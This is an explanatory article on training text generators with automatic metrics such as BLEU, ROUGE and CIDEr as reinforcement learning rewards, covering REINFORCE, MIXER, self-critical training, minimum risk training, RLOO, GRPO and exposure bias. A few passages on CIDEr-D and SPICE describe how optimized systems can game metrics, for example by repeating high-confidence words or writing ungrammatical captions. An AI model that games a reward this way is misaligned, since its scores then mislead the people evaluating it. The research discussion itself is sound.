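# Training text generators on automatic metrics before reinforcement learning from human feedback

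## Training text generators and scoring their output

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a reward function scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. From about 2015 to 2020, researchers applied this method to programs that translate sentences, summarize articles, caption images and hold conversations. The reward was usually an automatic metric, a hand-written formula that scores text without a human judge. Translation used BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a machine's translation shares with a human one. Summarization used ROUGE, and captioning used CIDEr. Researchers later turned to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward comes from a model trained to predict people's judgments.

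Nearly all of these programs went through a simpler kind of training before any reward came into play.

### Predicting the next token

A text generator works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), an imaginary model given the prefix "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. The generator picks one token, appends it to the prefix, and computes new probabilities for the token after that. The vocabulary includes a special end-of-sequence token, and generation stops when the generator picks it.

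A translation or captioning system also has an input $x$, the foreign sentence or the image. The probability of a whole output $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the input and on everything before it:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The equation is the chain rule of probability, so it is exact.

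The training data consist of inputs paired with references, texts that people wrote as acceptable outputs. Maximum-likelihood training looks for the $\theta$ that makes the references as probable as possible. In practice this means minimizing the following loss, where $y^*$ is the reference:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y^*_t \mid y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1}, x)$$

If the reference is "the cat sat on the mat", the training procedure gives the model the prefix "the" and raises the probability of "cat", then gives it "the cat" and raises the probability of "sat", and so on up to the end token. The prefix always comes from the reference, even when the model would have written something else (practitioners call this teacher forcing). The method takes little compute and is stable, because every position has a known answer and the loss changes smoothly with $\theta$.

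The loss at each position depends only on the probability of the reference token. If the reference token is "cat" and the model gives it a probability of 0.3, the loss is $-\ln 0.3$, about 1.2, whether the other 0.7 goes to "kitten" or to "parliament".

### Greedy decoding, beam search and sampling

A trained model assigns a probability to every possible text, but some procedure has to choose which one to output. There are too many texts to check them all. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) puts the vocabulary at about $10^4$ words and typical sentences at 10 to 30 words, which gives about $10^{40}$ candidates for 10-word sentences alone.

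Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. It is fast, but it can miss the most probable sequence. Suppose a model gives "a" a probability of 0.6 as the first word and "the" 0.4, and the best next word has probability 0.5 after "a" and 0.9 after "the". Greedy decoding picks "a" and ends with a pair whose joint probability is 0.30, although the best pair starting with "the" has a joint probability of 0.36.

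Beam search reduces such errors by keeping the $k$ best partial sequences. At each step it extends each one with likely next tokens, multiplies the probabilities, and keeps the $k$ most probable results. Greedy decoding is beam search with $k = 1$, and raising $k$ to 2 would be enough to find the better pair above. Ranzato and colleagues say that beam search usually adds one or two BLEU points (on the scale from 0 to 100) but makes decoding at least $k$ times slower.

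Sampling draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, so "all" would follow "So long and thanks for" in about 44 of 100 runs. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution first. A low temperature makes sampling close to greedy decoding, and a high one makes it close to picking tokens uniformly. According to the survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), sampling gives more varied text and avoids the repetitive loops that can occur when a method searches for the most probable output, although beam search still does well on tasks like translation. Systems trained on metric rewards with algorithms such as REINFORCE sampled during training but often produced their test output greedily or with beam search.

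### Four metrics and what they were for

Human evaluation is the obvious way to find out whether one system writes better than another, but it is expensive, slow and hard to reproduce, as Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) observed in *CIDEr* when they proposed their own substitute. An automatic metric let researchers score two systems against the same reference texts in minutes. The designers of the metrics had this use in mind, not training.

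**BLEU.** Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU for machine translation in 2002. It starts from n-grams, runs of $n$ consecutive words, and computes what share of the output's n-grams also occur in a reference. A plain share would be easy to inflate: against "the cat sat on the mat", the output "the the the the the the" would have six matching words out of six. BLEU therefore clips the count, so that an n-gram earns credit at most as often as it occurs in any single reference. With $C(g)$ for the count of n-gram $g$ in the output and $R(g)$ for its highest count in any one reference,

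$$p_n = \frac{\sum_g \min\big(C(g),\, R(g)\big)}{\sum_g C(g)}$$

and the output of six "the"s drops to $2/6$. The full score is a geometric mean of the precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \log p_n\Big), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ that of the closest reference. The common version, BLEU-4, uses $N = 4$ and equal weights $w_n = 1/4$. Precision by itself favours very short output, which is why the penalty is there. The two words "the cat" match the reference perfectly as far as they go, but the penalty multiplies their score by $e^{-2}$, about 0.14.

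Translation researchers normally calculate BLEU by pooling the counts over a whole test set before dividing. Vedantam and colleagues note that BLEU agrees well with human judgment at that level but poorly on individual sentences. But a reward has to score individual outputs.

**ROUGE.** Chin-Yew Lin's ROUGE, from 2004, is a family of metrics for summaries. A summary should cover what the reference covers, so ROUGE-N turns the fraction round and asks what share of the reference's n-grams the output contains:

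$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\sum_g \min\big(C(g),\, C_{\text{ref}}(g)\big)}{\sum_g C_{\text{ref}}(g)}$$

Recall of this sort favours long output, for the same reason that precision favours short output, and many researchers report an F-score that balances the two. ROUGE-L drops n-grams and uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference of $m$ words and an output of $c$ words,

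$$R = \frac{\text{LCS}}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{\text{LCS}}{c}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{(1 + \beta^2)\,P R}{R + \beta^2 P}$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of recall against precision, and $\beta = 1$ treats them equally.

**CIDEr.** An image has many good captions. Vedantam and colleagues wanted a metric for how closely a caption resembles what most people would write, and they wanted shared words like "giraffe" to count for more than shared words like "a". Each n-gram $k$ in a sentence $s$ gets the weight

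$$g_k(s) = \frac{h_k(s)}{\sum_l h_l(s)} \cdot \log \frac{|I|}{d_k}$$

where $h_k(s)$ is the number of times the n-gram occurs in the sentence, $|I|$ is the number of images in the dataset, and $d_k$ is the number of images with that n-gram in at least one reference. An n-gram found with every image has weight zero. The weights for n-grams of length $n$ form a vector $\mathbf{g}^n(s)$, and the metric takes the cosine similarity between the output's vector and that of each of the $m$ references $s_j$, then averages:

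$$\text{CIDEr}_n(c, S) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\mathbf{g}^n(c) \cdot \mathbf{g}^n(s_j)}{\lVert \mathbf{g}^n(c) \rVert\, \lVert \mathbf{g}^n(s_j) \rVert}, \qquad \text{CIDEr} = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{n=1}^{4} \text{CIDEr}_n$$

In these two formulas $c$ is the candidate caption and $S$ the set of its references.

**SPICE.** Shared n-grams don't reliably indicate shared meaning. In *SPICE*, Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016) give the example of two captions, one for a picture of a girl on a tennis court and the other for a picture of a giraffe in a field. Both contain the words "standing on top of a", so n-gram metrics score them as similar. SPICE instead uses a parser to turn each caption into a list of the objects it mentions, their attributes, and the relations between them. It then matches the generated caption's list against the combined list from the reference captions, accepting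 synonyms, and reports the F-score.

Anderson and colleagues tested SPICE on the 15 systems entered in a 2015 captioning challenge on the COCO image dataset, plus a set of human captions. They correlated each metric with the percentage of captions that people had rated as good as or better than a human one. The correlation was 0.88 for SPICE, 0.43 for CIDEr, 0.15 for ROUGE-L and 0.05 for BLEU-4. With only 16 data points, CIDEr's correlation is not significantly different from zero at the 5 percent level. The human captions also scored lower than the winning systems' captions on BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr, although the human captions were much better.

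A correlation like this is measured on text from existing systems, so it is weak evidence about the text an optimizer will find when it searches for high scores. *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) sets two requirements for a metric, that captions people like should score high and that people should like any caption that scores high. Evaluations had mostly tested the first requirement.

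Vedantam and colleagues found that repeating high-confidence words in a long sentence could raise a caption's CIDEr score, and they published a variant that is harder to game, CIDEr-D, alongside the original metric. CIDEr-D clips repeated n-grams as BLEU does and stops treating different forms of a word as the same. It also lowers the score as the caption's length moves further from the reference's, so that a difference of six words multiplies the score by about 0.61. CIDEr-D also multiplies scores by 10, so published scores can exceed 1. Anderson and colleagues warned that their captioning metric, SPICE, ignores fluency, so a system could game it with ungrammatical captions that name the right objects and relations.

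### Six words in two orders

Let the reference be "the cat sat on the mat" and the output "the mat sat on the cat".

| Metric | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 6 of 6 words match | 1.0 |
| ROUGE-2 | 4 of 5 word pairs match | 0.8 |
| ROUGE-L | longest common subsequence "the sat on the", 4 of 6 words | 0.67 |
| BLEU-4 | precisions 1, 0.8, 0.25 and 0; no brevity penalty | 0 |

The ROUGE-1 score is perfect because ROUGE-1 ignores word order. ROUGE-2 compares pairs of adjacent words, and swapping the two nouns breaks only one of the reference's five pairs ("cat sat"). ROUGE-L matches every word except the two nouns. None of the three metrics can detect that the output puts the mat on top of the cat.

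BLEU-4 gives zero because no run of four words survives the swap, and a geometric mean with one zero in it is zero. This score looks right only by accident, since a correct paraphrase, "a feline lay upon the rug", also gets zero, as would a random string of words. The paraphrase's ROUGE-1 is 0.17, far below that of the sentence with the meaning reversed. Over a whole test set the problem mostly disappears, since some sentence will contain a matching run of four words. On single sentences, though, a training algorithm would get the same zero for a near miss and for gibberish, so researchers smooth the score by adding a little to the empty counts. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) did this when it used BLEU as a reward.

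CIDEr depends on how rare each n-gram is in the dataset. If all n-grams were equally rare, the four cosine similarities would be 1, 0.8, 0.25 and 0, and their ordinary average would give a CIDEr score of 0.51. SPICE comes closest to detecting the mistake. Both sentences mention a cat and a mat, but the relation (cat, sit on, mat) has become (mat, sit on, cat), and SPICE gives no partial credit for a relation with the wrong objects. Two of three items match, so the false sentence still gets a generous score of 0.67.

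### Two reasons to train on the metric

In November 2015, Ranzato and colleagues, then at Facebook AI Research, gave two reasons for making such formulas the goal of training.

They named the first one exposure bias. During maximum-likelihood training, the model conditions only on prefixes from the references, but when it generates, it conditions on its own prefixes, which may contain mistakes. If a captioning model should write "the cat sat on the mat" but picks "mat" as its second word, it must continue from "the mat", a prefix it never saw with this image in training. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) had described the same discrepancy a few months earlier in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They feared that early mistakes would quickly multiply, since each one pushes the model further from its training data. Later researchers disagreed about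 how much damage this does in practice.

The second reason is loss-evaluation mismatch, as Wiseman and Rush (2016) call it in *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning as Beam-Search Optimization*. Researchers trained models to minimize a loss on single words but judged them by BLEU or ROUGE on whole outputs. The loss can improve while the scores get worse. Bengio and colleagues, for example, added dropout to a captioning model, randomly switching off parts of the network during training to prevent overfitting. The model's likelihood improved, but its BLEU-4 fell from 28.8 to 28.1 and its CIDEr from 89.5 to 87.0.

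The natural remedy is to train on the metric instead of the loss, but ordinary gradient training cannot do this. A tiny change in the parameters usually leaves the output text and its score unchanged, and occasionally swaps a word and makes the score jump, so there is no useful gradient to follow. Reinforcement learning works here because it needs only the value of the score, not its derivative. It also trains on text that the model itself has generated, so Ranzato and colleagues could offer one method for both problems. The argument for training on the metric assumes that a higher BLEU or ROUGE score is worth having for its own sake.

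### From metric rewards to RLHF

Ranzato and colleagues used BLEU as the reward for translation and captioning, and ROUGE-2 for headline writing. In 2016 Shiqi Shen and colleagues applied minimum risk training to neural translation. This method weights a set of sampled outputs by probability and score. That December Liu and colleagues trained captioning systems on CIDEr, on SPICE and on a sum of the two. In 2017 Romain Paulus and colleagues used a ROUGE score as the reward for summarizing full news articles.

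Learned rewards replaced automatic metrics in stages. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI trained summarizers with a reward model, a network that had learned from people's choices between pairs of summaries. In 2022, the company used the same approach for models that follow general instructions. By May 2025, Chang and colleagues described reward models as central to this kind of training. They listed unstable training and degraded text among the problems with earlier metric rewards, but then trained language models on BLEU again. About half of their reference texts came from other language models.

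## Turning a metric score into a training signal

The BLEU or ROUGE score of a single output has no useful gradient, but the average score of a model that samples its output does. A small change in the parameters $\theta$ makes some texts slightly more likely and others slightly less, and the average moves smoothly with them. Reinforcement learning maximizes this average, the expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[r(y)\big] = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)$$

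where $r(y)$ is the metric score of the output $y$.

### The gradient of an expected score

Only the probabilities in this sum depend on $\theta$. The BLEU score of a given sentence against a given reference stays the same however the model changes, so the gradient is $\sum_y r(y)\, \nabla_\theta p_\theta(y \mid x)$. Nobody can compute that directly, because the sum runs over every possible text. But the derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$, and substituting this turns the sum back into an average:

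$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, uses sampling to estimate the gradient of the average score. It samples an output, scores it, and takes a step in the direction $r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$. The score only multiplies a gradient, so the metric can be any program that returns a number. REINFORCE is in effect maximum-likelihood training with the model's own outputs in place of the references, each weighted by its score.

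### Baselines, and one update in numbers

The estimate is right on average but very noisy. BLEU and ROUGE are never negative, so the rule as it stands raises the probability of every text the model happens to sample, good or bad. Bad texts lose out only in the long run, because good ones rise faster and the probabilities must sum to 1. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, give the short proof that this leaves the average gradient unchanged:

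$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta p_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The proof works for any $b$ that does not depend on the sampled output.

At each position the network produces one number per token, the logit $s_k$, and the softmax function converts the logits to probabilities, $p_k = e^{s_k} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$. Treating $-(r - b) \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ as the loss and differentiating with respect to the logits gives

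$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k} = (r - b)\big(p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = \text{chosen token}]\big)$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for the token that the model sampled and 0 for all others. The second factor is the maximum-likelihood gradient, with the sampled token as what Ranzato and colleagues call a surrogate target. The first factor decides whether the update moves towards that target or away from it, and how far.

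Suppose the reference is "the cat sat on the mat", the model has written "the cat sat on the", and the last word can only be "mat", "rug" or "bus". The reward $r$ is the ROUGE-2 score. Ending with "mat" scores 1.0, and ending with "rug" or "bus" scores 0.8, since four of the five word pairs still match. If the baseline $b$ is 0.8 and the model samples "mat", then $r - b = 0.2$.

| Token | Probability | $p_k - \mathbf{1}$ | Gradient | New probability |
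|---|---|---|---|---|
| rug | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| mat | 0.30 | −0.70 | −0.14 | 0.35 |
| bus | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

The last column subtracts the gradient from the logits directly. Real training adjusts the parameters, which shift the logits by much less.

If the model had sampled "bus", $r - b$ would be zero and nothing would change. Without a baseline, the factor would be 0.8, and the same step would double the probability of "bus" to 0.40. The logit of "mat" rises by an average of 0.042 per sample with or without the baseline, but the variance of that change is about 45 times as large without it.

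### MIXER: starting from maximum likelihood

Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to converge from a random start in any reasonable time. An untrained model effectively chooses among about 10,000 words at every step. Nearly everything it samples is incoherent and scores near zero, so the rewards differ too little to learn from. After maximum-likelihood training on one of their datasets, a good model effectively chose among only about 50 words.

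Their algorithm, MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce), therefore hands over to REINFORCE gradually. For captions the schedule was:

1. Train with maximum likelihood for 20 epochs (passes through the data).
2. For the next five epochs, use maximum likelihood on all but the last two words of each caption. The model samples those two words itself, and REINFORCE trains them on the score of the whole caption.
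3. Every five epochs, give REINFORCE two more words, until it covers the entire caption.

Training for translation began with 25 epochs and then moved back three words at a time. The baseline was a linear regression that predicts the final score from the network's internal state at each position. The regression's error was kept from flowing back into the network to prevent a feedback loop.

The pretraining was essential, but the gradual schedule probably was not. *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction* (Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues, 2016) started REINFORCE from a maximum-likelihood model without the schedule. On the German–English data Ranzato and colleagues used, it reached 20.9 BLEU with greedy decoding, against 20.7 for MIXER, although its maximum-likelihood model was also stronger (19.3 against 17.7). Rennie and colleagues found that captioning models trained faster without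 the schedule and scored as well or better.

### One score for every token

REINFORCE multiplies the gradient at every position by the same $r - b$, the sentence's score minus a baseline. If the model writes "the cat sat on the bus" and scores below the baseline, the update makes "cat" less likely along with "bus". Working out which tokens raised or lowered the score is the credit assignment problem. Zhang, Sung and colleagues (2017), in *Actor-Critic Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, called the assumption that every token contributes equally "clearly invalid".

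The gradient is still correct on average. Over many samples, a correct word such as "cat" will appear in outputs that score above the baseline more often than a wrong word would in its place. But the gradient is noisy, and more so for longer texts.

#### Monte Carlo rollouts

Liu and colleagues estimated a separate value for each token. After each sampled token $y_t$, their program lets the model finish the caption $K$ times, scores all $K$ captions, and averages:

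$$Q(y_{1:t-1}, y_t) \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} r\big(y_{1:t},\, y^{(k)}_{t+1:T}\big)$$

A good word now gets credit even if the original sample went wrong later. A small network supplies the baseline for each position. The extra completions need no gradients and can run in parallel, so training took only about twice as long as maximum likelihood training.

Liu and colleagues also reimplemented MIXER and found it unstable and sensitive to the schedule, the learning rate and the scaling of the baseline's gradient. The MIXER curve they published was the best of ten runs, while the curve for their own method came from a single run that gave similar results when repeated. With a weighted sum of captioning metrics as the reward, MIXER reached a CIDEr of 92.4 and rollouts reached 101.3, compared with 94.7 for maximum likelihood (CIDEr scores here and below are multiplied by 100).

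However, much of that gap came from the optimizer. Ranzato and colleagues had used plain stochastic gradient descent. When Liu and colleagues switched to a well-tuned Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, MIXER's score rose to 99.1. MIXER also converged slowly partly because it spent its first 500,000 steps on maximum-likelihood training, even though the model had already had plenty.

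#### A learned critic

Bahdanau and colleagues trained a second network, the critic, to predict the values that rollouts measure. The critic reads the reference translation. The translation model (the actor) cannot do that at test time, but nobody needs the critic then. For each prefix the critic predicts, for every token in the vocabulary, what further score the model can expect if it picks that token and goes on sampling. The update then covers all tokens $a$, including those the model did not pick:

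$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \sum_t \sum_a \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(a \mid y_{1:t-1}, x)\; \hat{Q}(a;\, y_{1:t-1})$$

Training has three stages. First the actor learns by maximum likelihood. Then the critic learns from the actor's samples while the actor stays fixed, and finally both train together. The critic's target for a token is

$$q_t = r_t + \sum_a p_\theta(a \mid y_{1:t}, x)\, \hat{Q}(a;\, y_{1:t})$$

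where $r_t$ is the amount by which the token changes the metric score of the partial translation. The value of a token should equal what it gains immediately plus the average predicted value of the next one.

This estimate varies less than that of REINFORCE, but it is biased because the critic's errors affect what the actor learns. The critic sometimes gave very high values to words that the actor almost never tried, and training could diverge until Bahdanau and colleagues penalized the spread of the critic's predictions. They also had to compute the critic's training targets from a slowly updated copy of it, because joint training "did not work at all" without the lag.

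With greedy decoding on the German–English data, full actor-critic training reached 21.7 BLEU, while REINFORCE using the critic only as a baseline reached 22.2. On an English–French dataset with over 12 million sentence pairs, and with a maximum-likelihood term added to both methods, actor-critic training scored higher, at 30.9 against 29.8. Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that REINFORCE's noisier gradient had helped on the small German–English dataset by preventing overfitting.

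### Self-critical training

Rennie and colleagues, then at IBM, found a baseline that needs no second network. They let the model caption the same image greedily and use the score of that caption, $\hat{y}$:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \big(r(y) - r(\hat{y})\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Training makes a sampled caption more likely only if it scores higher than the greedy caption, which the system would produce at test time. The gradient stays unbiased because the greedy caption does not depend on the sample, and the only extra computation is generating one more caption. The baseline of 0.8 in the cat example was the score of the greedy choice, "rug".

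They compared the method with MIXER on the COCO dataset, using the same captioning model, CIDEr as the reward, and MIXER's schedule:

| Training | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 90.9 |
| MIXER without a baseline | 101.9 |
| MIXER | 104.9 |
| Self-critical training | 106.3 |

Training on CIDEr with no baseline accounted for 11 of the 15.4 points between the first and last rows. Self-critical training has only a small advantage over a learned baseline. With a stronger model, no schedule and four random starts per method, it averaged 113.8, compared with 113.2 for a learned baseline and 110.4 for REINFORCE without a learned baseline. In the first epoch, the self-critical gradient was noisier than the gradient with a learned baseline, because most samples scored far below the greedy caption.

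Evidence is mixed on whether finer credit assignment helps captioning. Rennie and colleagues tried a separate baseline for each word, computed by completing the sampled prefix with greedy decoding, and saw no significant gain. Zhang and colleagues subtracted a value network's prediction at each position and got a CIDEr of 116.2, compared with 114.0 for their own implementation of self-critical training. Captions are short, which limits the benefit of finer credit assignment.

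Self-critical training became the standard method for captioning. By 2020 researchers had also applied it to summarization, reading comprehension and speech recognition, according to *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (2020).

### Minimum risk training

Translation researchers had another way to train on a metric, which they had used on pre-neural systems since the early 2000s. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, adapted it to neural networks. For each source sentence their program draws up to 100 translations from the model, removes duplicates, and adds the reference. Call this set $S$. Each candidate $y$ has a loss $\Delta(y)$, normally its smoothed sentence-level BLEU with a minus sign. The risk is the weighted average loss:

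$$R(\theta) = \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\, \Delta(y), \qquad Q(y) = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y' \in S} p_\theta(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

In their illustration, three candidates have losses of −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. A model that gives them weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has a risk of −0.50. Changing the weights to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 lowers the risk to −0.83.

Shen and colleagues set the exponent $\alpha$ to 0.005, and BLEU was sharply lower at 0.1. At 0.005 the weights are almost equal, since a candidate with ten billion times the model probability of another gets only about 12 percent more weight.

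Differentiating the risk shows how close the method is to REINFORCE:

$$\nabla_\theta R = \alpha \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\, \big(\Delta(y) - R\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The average loss of the candidates serves as a baseline, although the method does not add one explicitly. Two differences remain. The reference is always among the candidates and has the lowest possible loss, so the update also moves the model towards the reference, as maximum likelihood does. Later researchers also proved that the method does not exactly maximize the expected score, because $Q$ is not the model's own distribution.

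### From caption baselines to GRPO

Comparing several outputs for the same input was an early idea. Bahdanau and colleagues mention a strong translation system from 2016 that used REINFORCE with a baseline computed from multiple samples. In 2019, Kool, van Hoof and Welling, in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, proposed scoring each sample against the other samples for the same input, which keeps the gradient unbiased. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* applied this baseline to captioning in 2020 and got better results than with the greedy baseline, without extra computation.

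RLHF for language models at first relied on critics again. Its standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a critic that is usually as large as the language model itself. *Back to Basics* (2024) argued that this is needlessly complicated for a model that has already had extensive pretraining, and found that REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. It did better still with the baseline of Kool and colleagues, under the name REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO). In the same month *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which also drops the critic and uses the average score of the whole group. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) writes the two baselines for a group of $G$ responses side by side:

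$$b_{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{j} r_j, \qquad b_{\text{RLOO}}(i) = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \ne i} r_j$$

The difference is smaller than it looks. Subtracting the first from $r_i$ gives exactly $(G-1)/G$ times the result of subtracting the second, so for a given group size the two updates are proportional. The larger change is GRPO's next step, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives as

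$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model in the cat example samples "mat", "rug", "rug" and "bus", with scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8. RLOO multiplies the gradient for "mat" by 0.2. GRPO multiplies it by 1.73, and would do the same if the other three had scored zero, because dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of the difference. If all four score the same, the model learns nothing from them under either method, which *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls GRPO's "one blind spot". GRPO also limits the size of each update and usually includes a KL penalty, which grows as the model drifts away from the starting model.

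Several recent works connect these methods with the older ones. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relates RLOO and GRPO to the baseline of Kool and colleagues. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) describes ReMax, a language-model algorithm which, like self-critical training, uses the reward of the greedy response as its baseline. For code completion, *CoRoVA* (2025) compared PPO, GRPO and self-critical training and chose the last because one greedy output takes less computation than training on a whole group.

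Liang (2025), in *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning*, tested GRPO on image captioning, the task self-critical training was developed for. A model that started with a CIDEr score of 84.3 reached 97.6 with self-critical training and 100.0 with GRPO. On a smaller dataset, self-critical training occasionally collapsed, while GRPO remained stable. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the baseline, because GRPO also used five samples per image, limits on each update and a KL penalty.

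None of this solved credit assignment. GRPO still gives every token of a response the same advantage $A_i$, and a response may now be thousands of tokens long, whereas a COCO caption had about ten.

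## Exposure bias as a reason for reinforcement learning

Ranzato and colleagues wanted reinforcement learning to cure exposure bias, the mismatch between the reference prefixes a model trains on and the prefixes it writes for itself. Their argument makes four claims:

1. Maximum-likelihood training never makes a model continue from its own mistakes.
2. When the model generates text, one mistake therefore leads to more, and long outputs go badly wrong.
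3. To prevent this, the model has to train on its own output.
4. Training on its own output takes reinforcement learning.

The first claim is true by construction. The evidence that mistakes compound is mixed, and training on the model's own output has helped in some settings but not others. The last claim is false, since several methods train on a model's own output without any reward.

### How mistakes could compound

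The mathematics of compounding mistakes comes from imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert's actions, such as a driver's steering. In the simplest version, the program trains only on situations the expert encountered. Maximum-likelihood training is an example of this version, with the writer of the reference as the expert and each token as an action. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a bound on the resulting errors in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, and this bound grows with the square of the task's length.

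Suppose a model picks a wrong token with probability $\varepsilon$ when the prefix is correct. If somebody corrected the prefix after every token, the model would make $T\varepsilon$ mistakes on average in a text of $T$ tokens. Without corrections, a single mistake can lead to a prefix unlike anything in the training data, and all the remaining tokens may then be wrong. Each of the $T$ tokens has at most probability $\varepsilon$ of being the first mistake, and at most $T$ tokens are wrong as a result, so the model makes at most $T^2\varepsilon$ mistakes on average.

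Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a sequence-prediction example in which mistakes really do grow this way. A simple case with the same arithmetic is a set of texts that each repeat one symbol, either all A or all B. The model copies the previous symbol and gets it right 99 percent of the time. If it slips from A to B, it goes on copying B, and every symbol is wrong until a second slip puts it right. The expected number of wrong symbols is

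$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1 - (1 - 2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ this gives:

| Length $T$ | Mistakes with corrected prefixes | Mistakes with the model's own prefixes | Upper bound $T^2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.86 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 28.7 | 100 |

Going from 10 symbols to 20 multiplies the mistakes by 3.6, close to the factor of 4 that quadratic growth would give.

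The copying model does so badly because its only input is the previous symbol. A translation system can also use the source sentence at every step. For this reason, Schmidt (2019) argued in *Generalization in Generation* that the words a system has already written matter less in translation than in free-form writing.

### Why the usual loss may avoid compounding

The quadratic bound takes the error rate $\varepsilon$ as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked how good a model will be after training on $n$ expert demonstrations with the logarithmic loss, which is the loss of maximum-likelihood training. If training chooses among $|\Pi|$ possible models and one of them matches the expert exactly, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$

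$$D_H^2(\text{model}, \text{expert}) \le \frac{2 \log(|\Pi| / \delta)}{n}$$

where $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The distributions here are over whole texts, and the length $T$ does not appear in the bound. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the model's expected score is at most $4R\,D_H^2$ below the expert's, where $R$ is the highest total score possible. BLEU and ROUGE have a fixed maximum however long the text is, so $R$ brings in no length factor either.

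This works because the sum of the token losses is the negative log-probability of the whole text, so minimizing it fits the model to whole texts, not just single tokens. The proof bounds the chance that the model departs from the expert anywhere in the text. A model that departs in one text out of 100 loses at most a hundredth of the maximum score, even if everything after the departure is worthless.

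The result depends on using the same parameters at every position, as transformers do. If the expert's choices are partly random, as people's choices of words are, the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, but it still does not depend on length if the total score has a fixed maximum. Foster and colleagues trained programs to imitate experts in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, and the imitators did no worse on longer tasks. In a simplified language experiment, length made little difference, but the results were less clear-cut.

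Schmidt had made a similar point without the theorem. Maximizing likelihood involves reference prefixes because the chain rule of probability conditions each token on the reference tokens before it. A flexible enough model trained this way can match the training distribution, and then its own prefixes look like reference prefixes. Schmidt concluded that people who complain of exposure bias are in fact complaining that models generalize badly by some measure other than likelihood, and that they usually don't state the measure.

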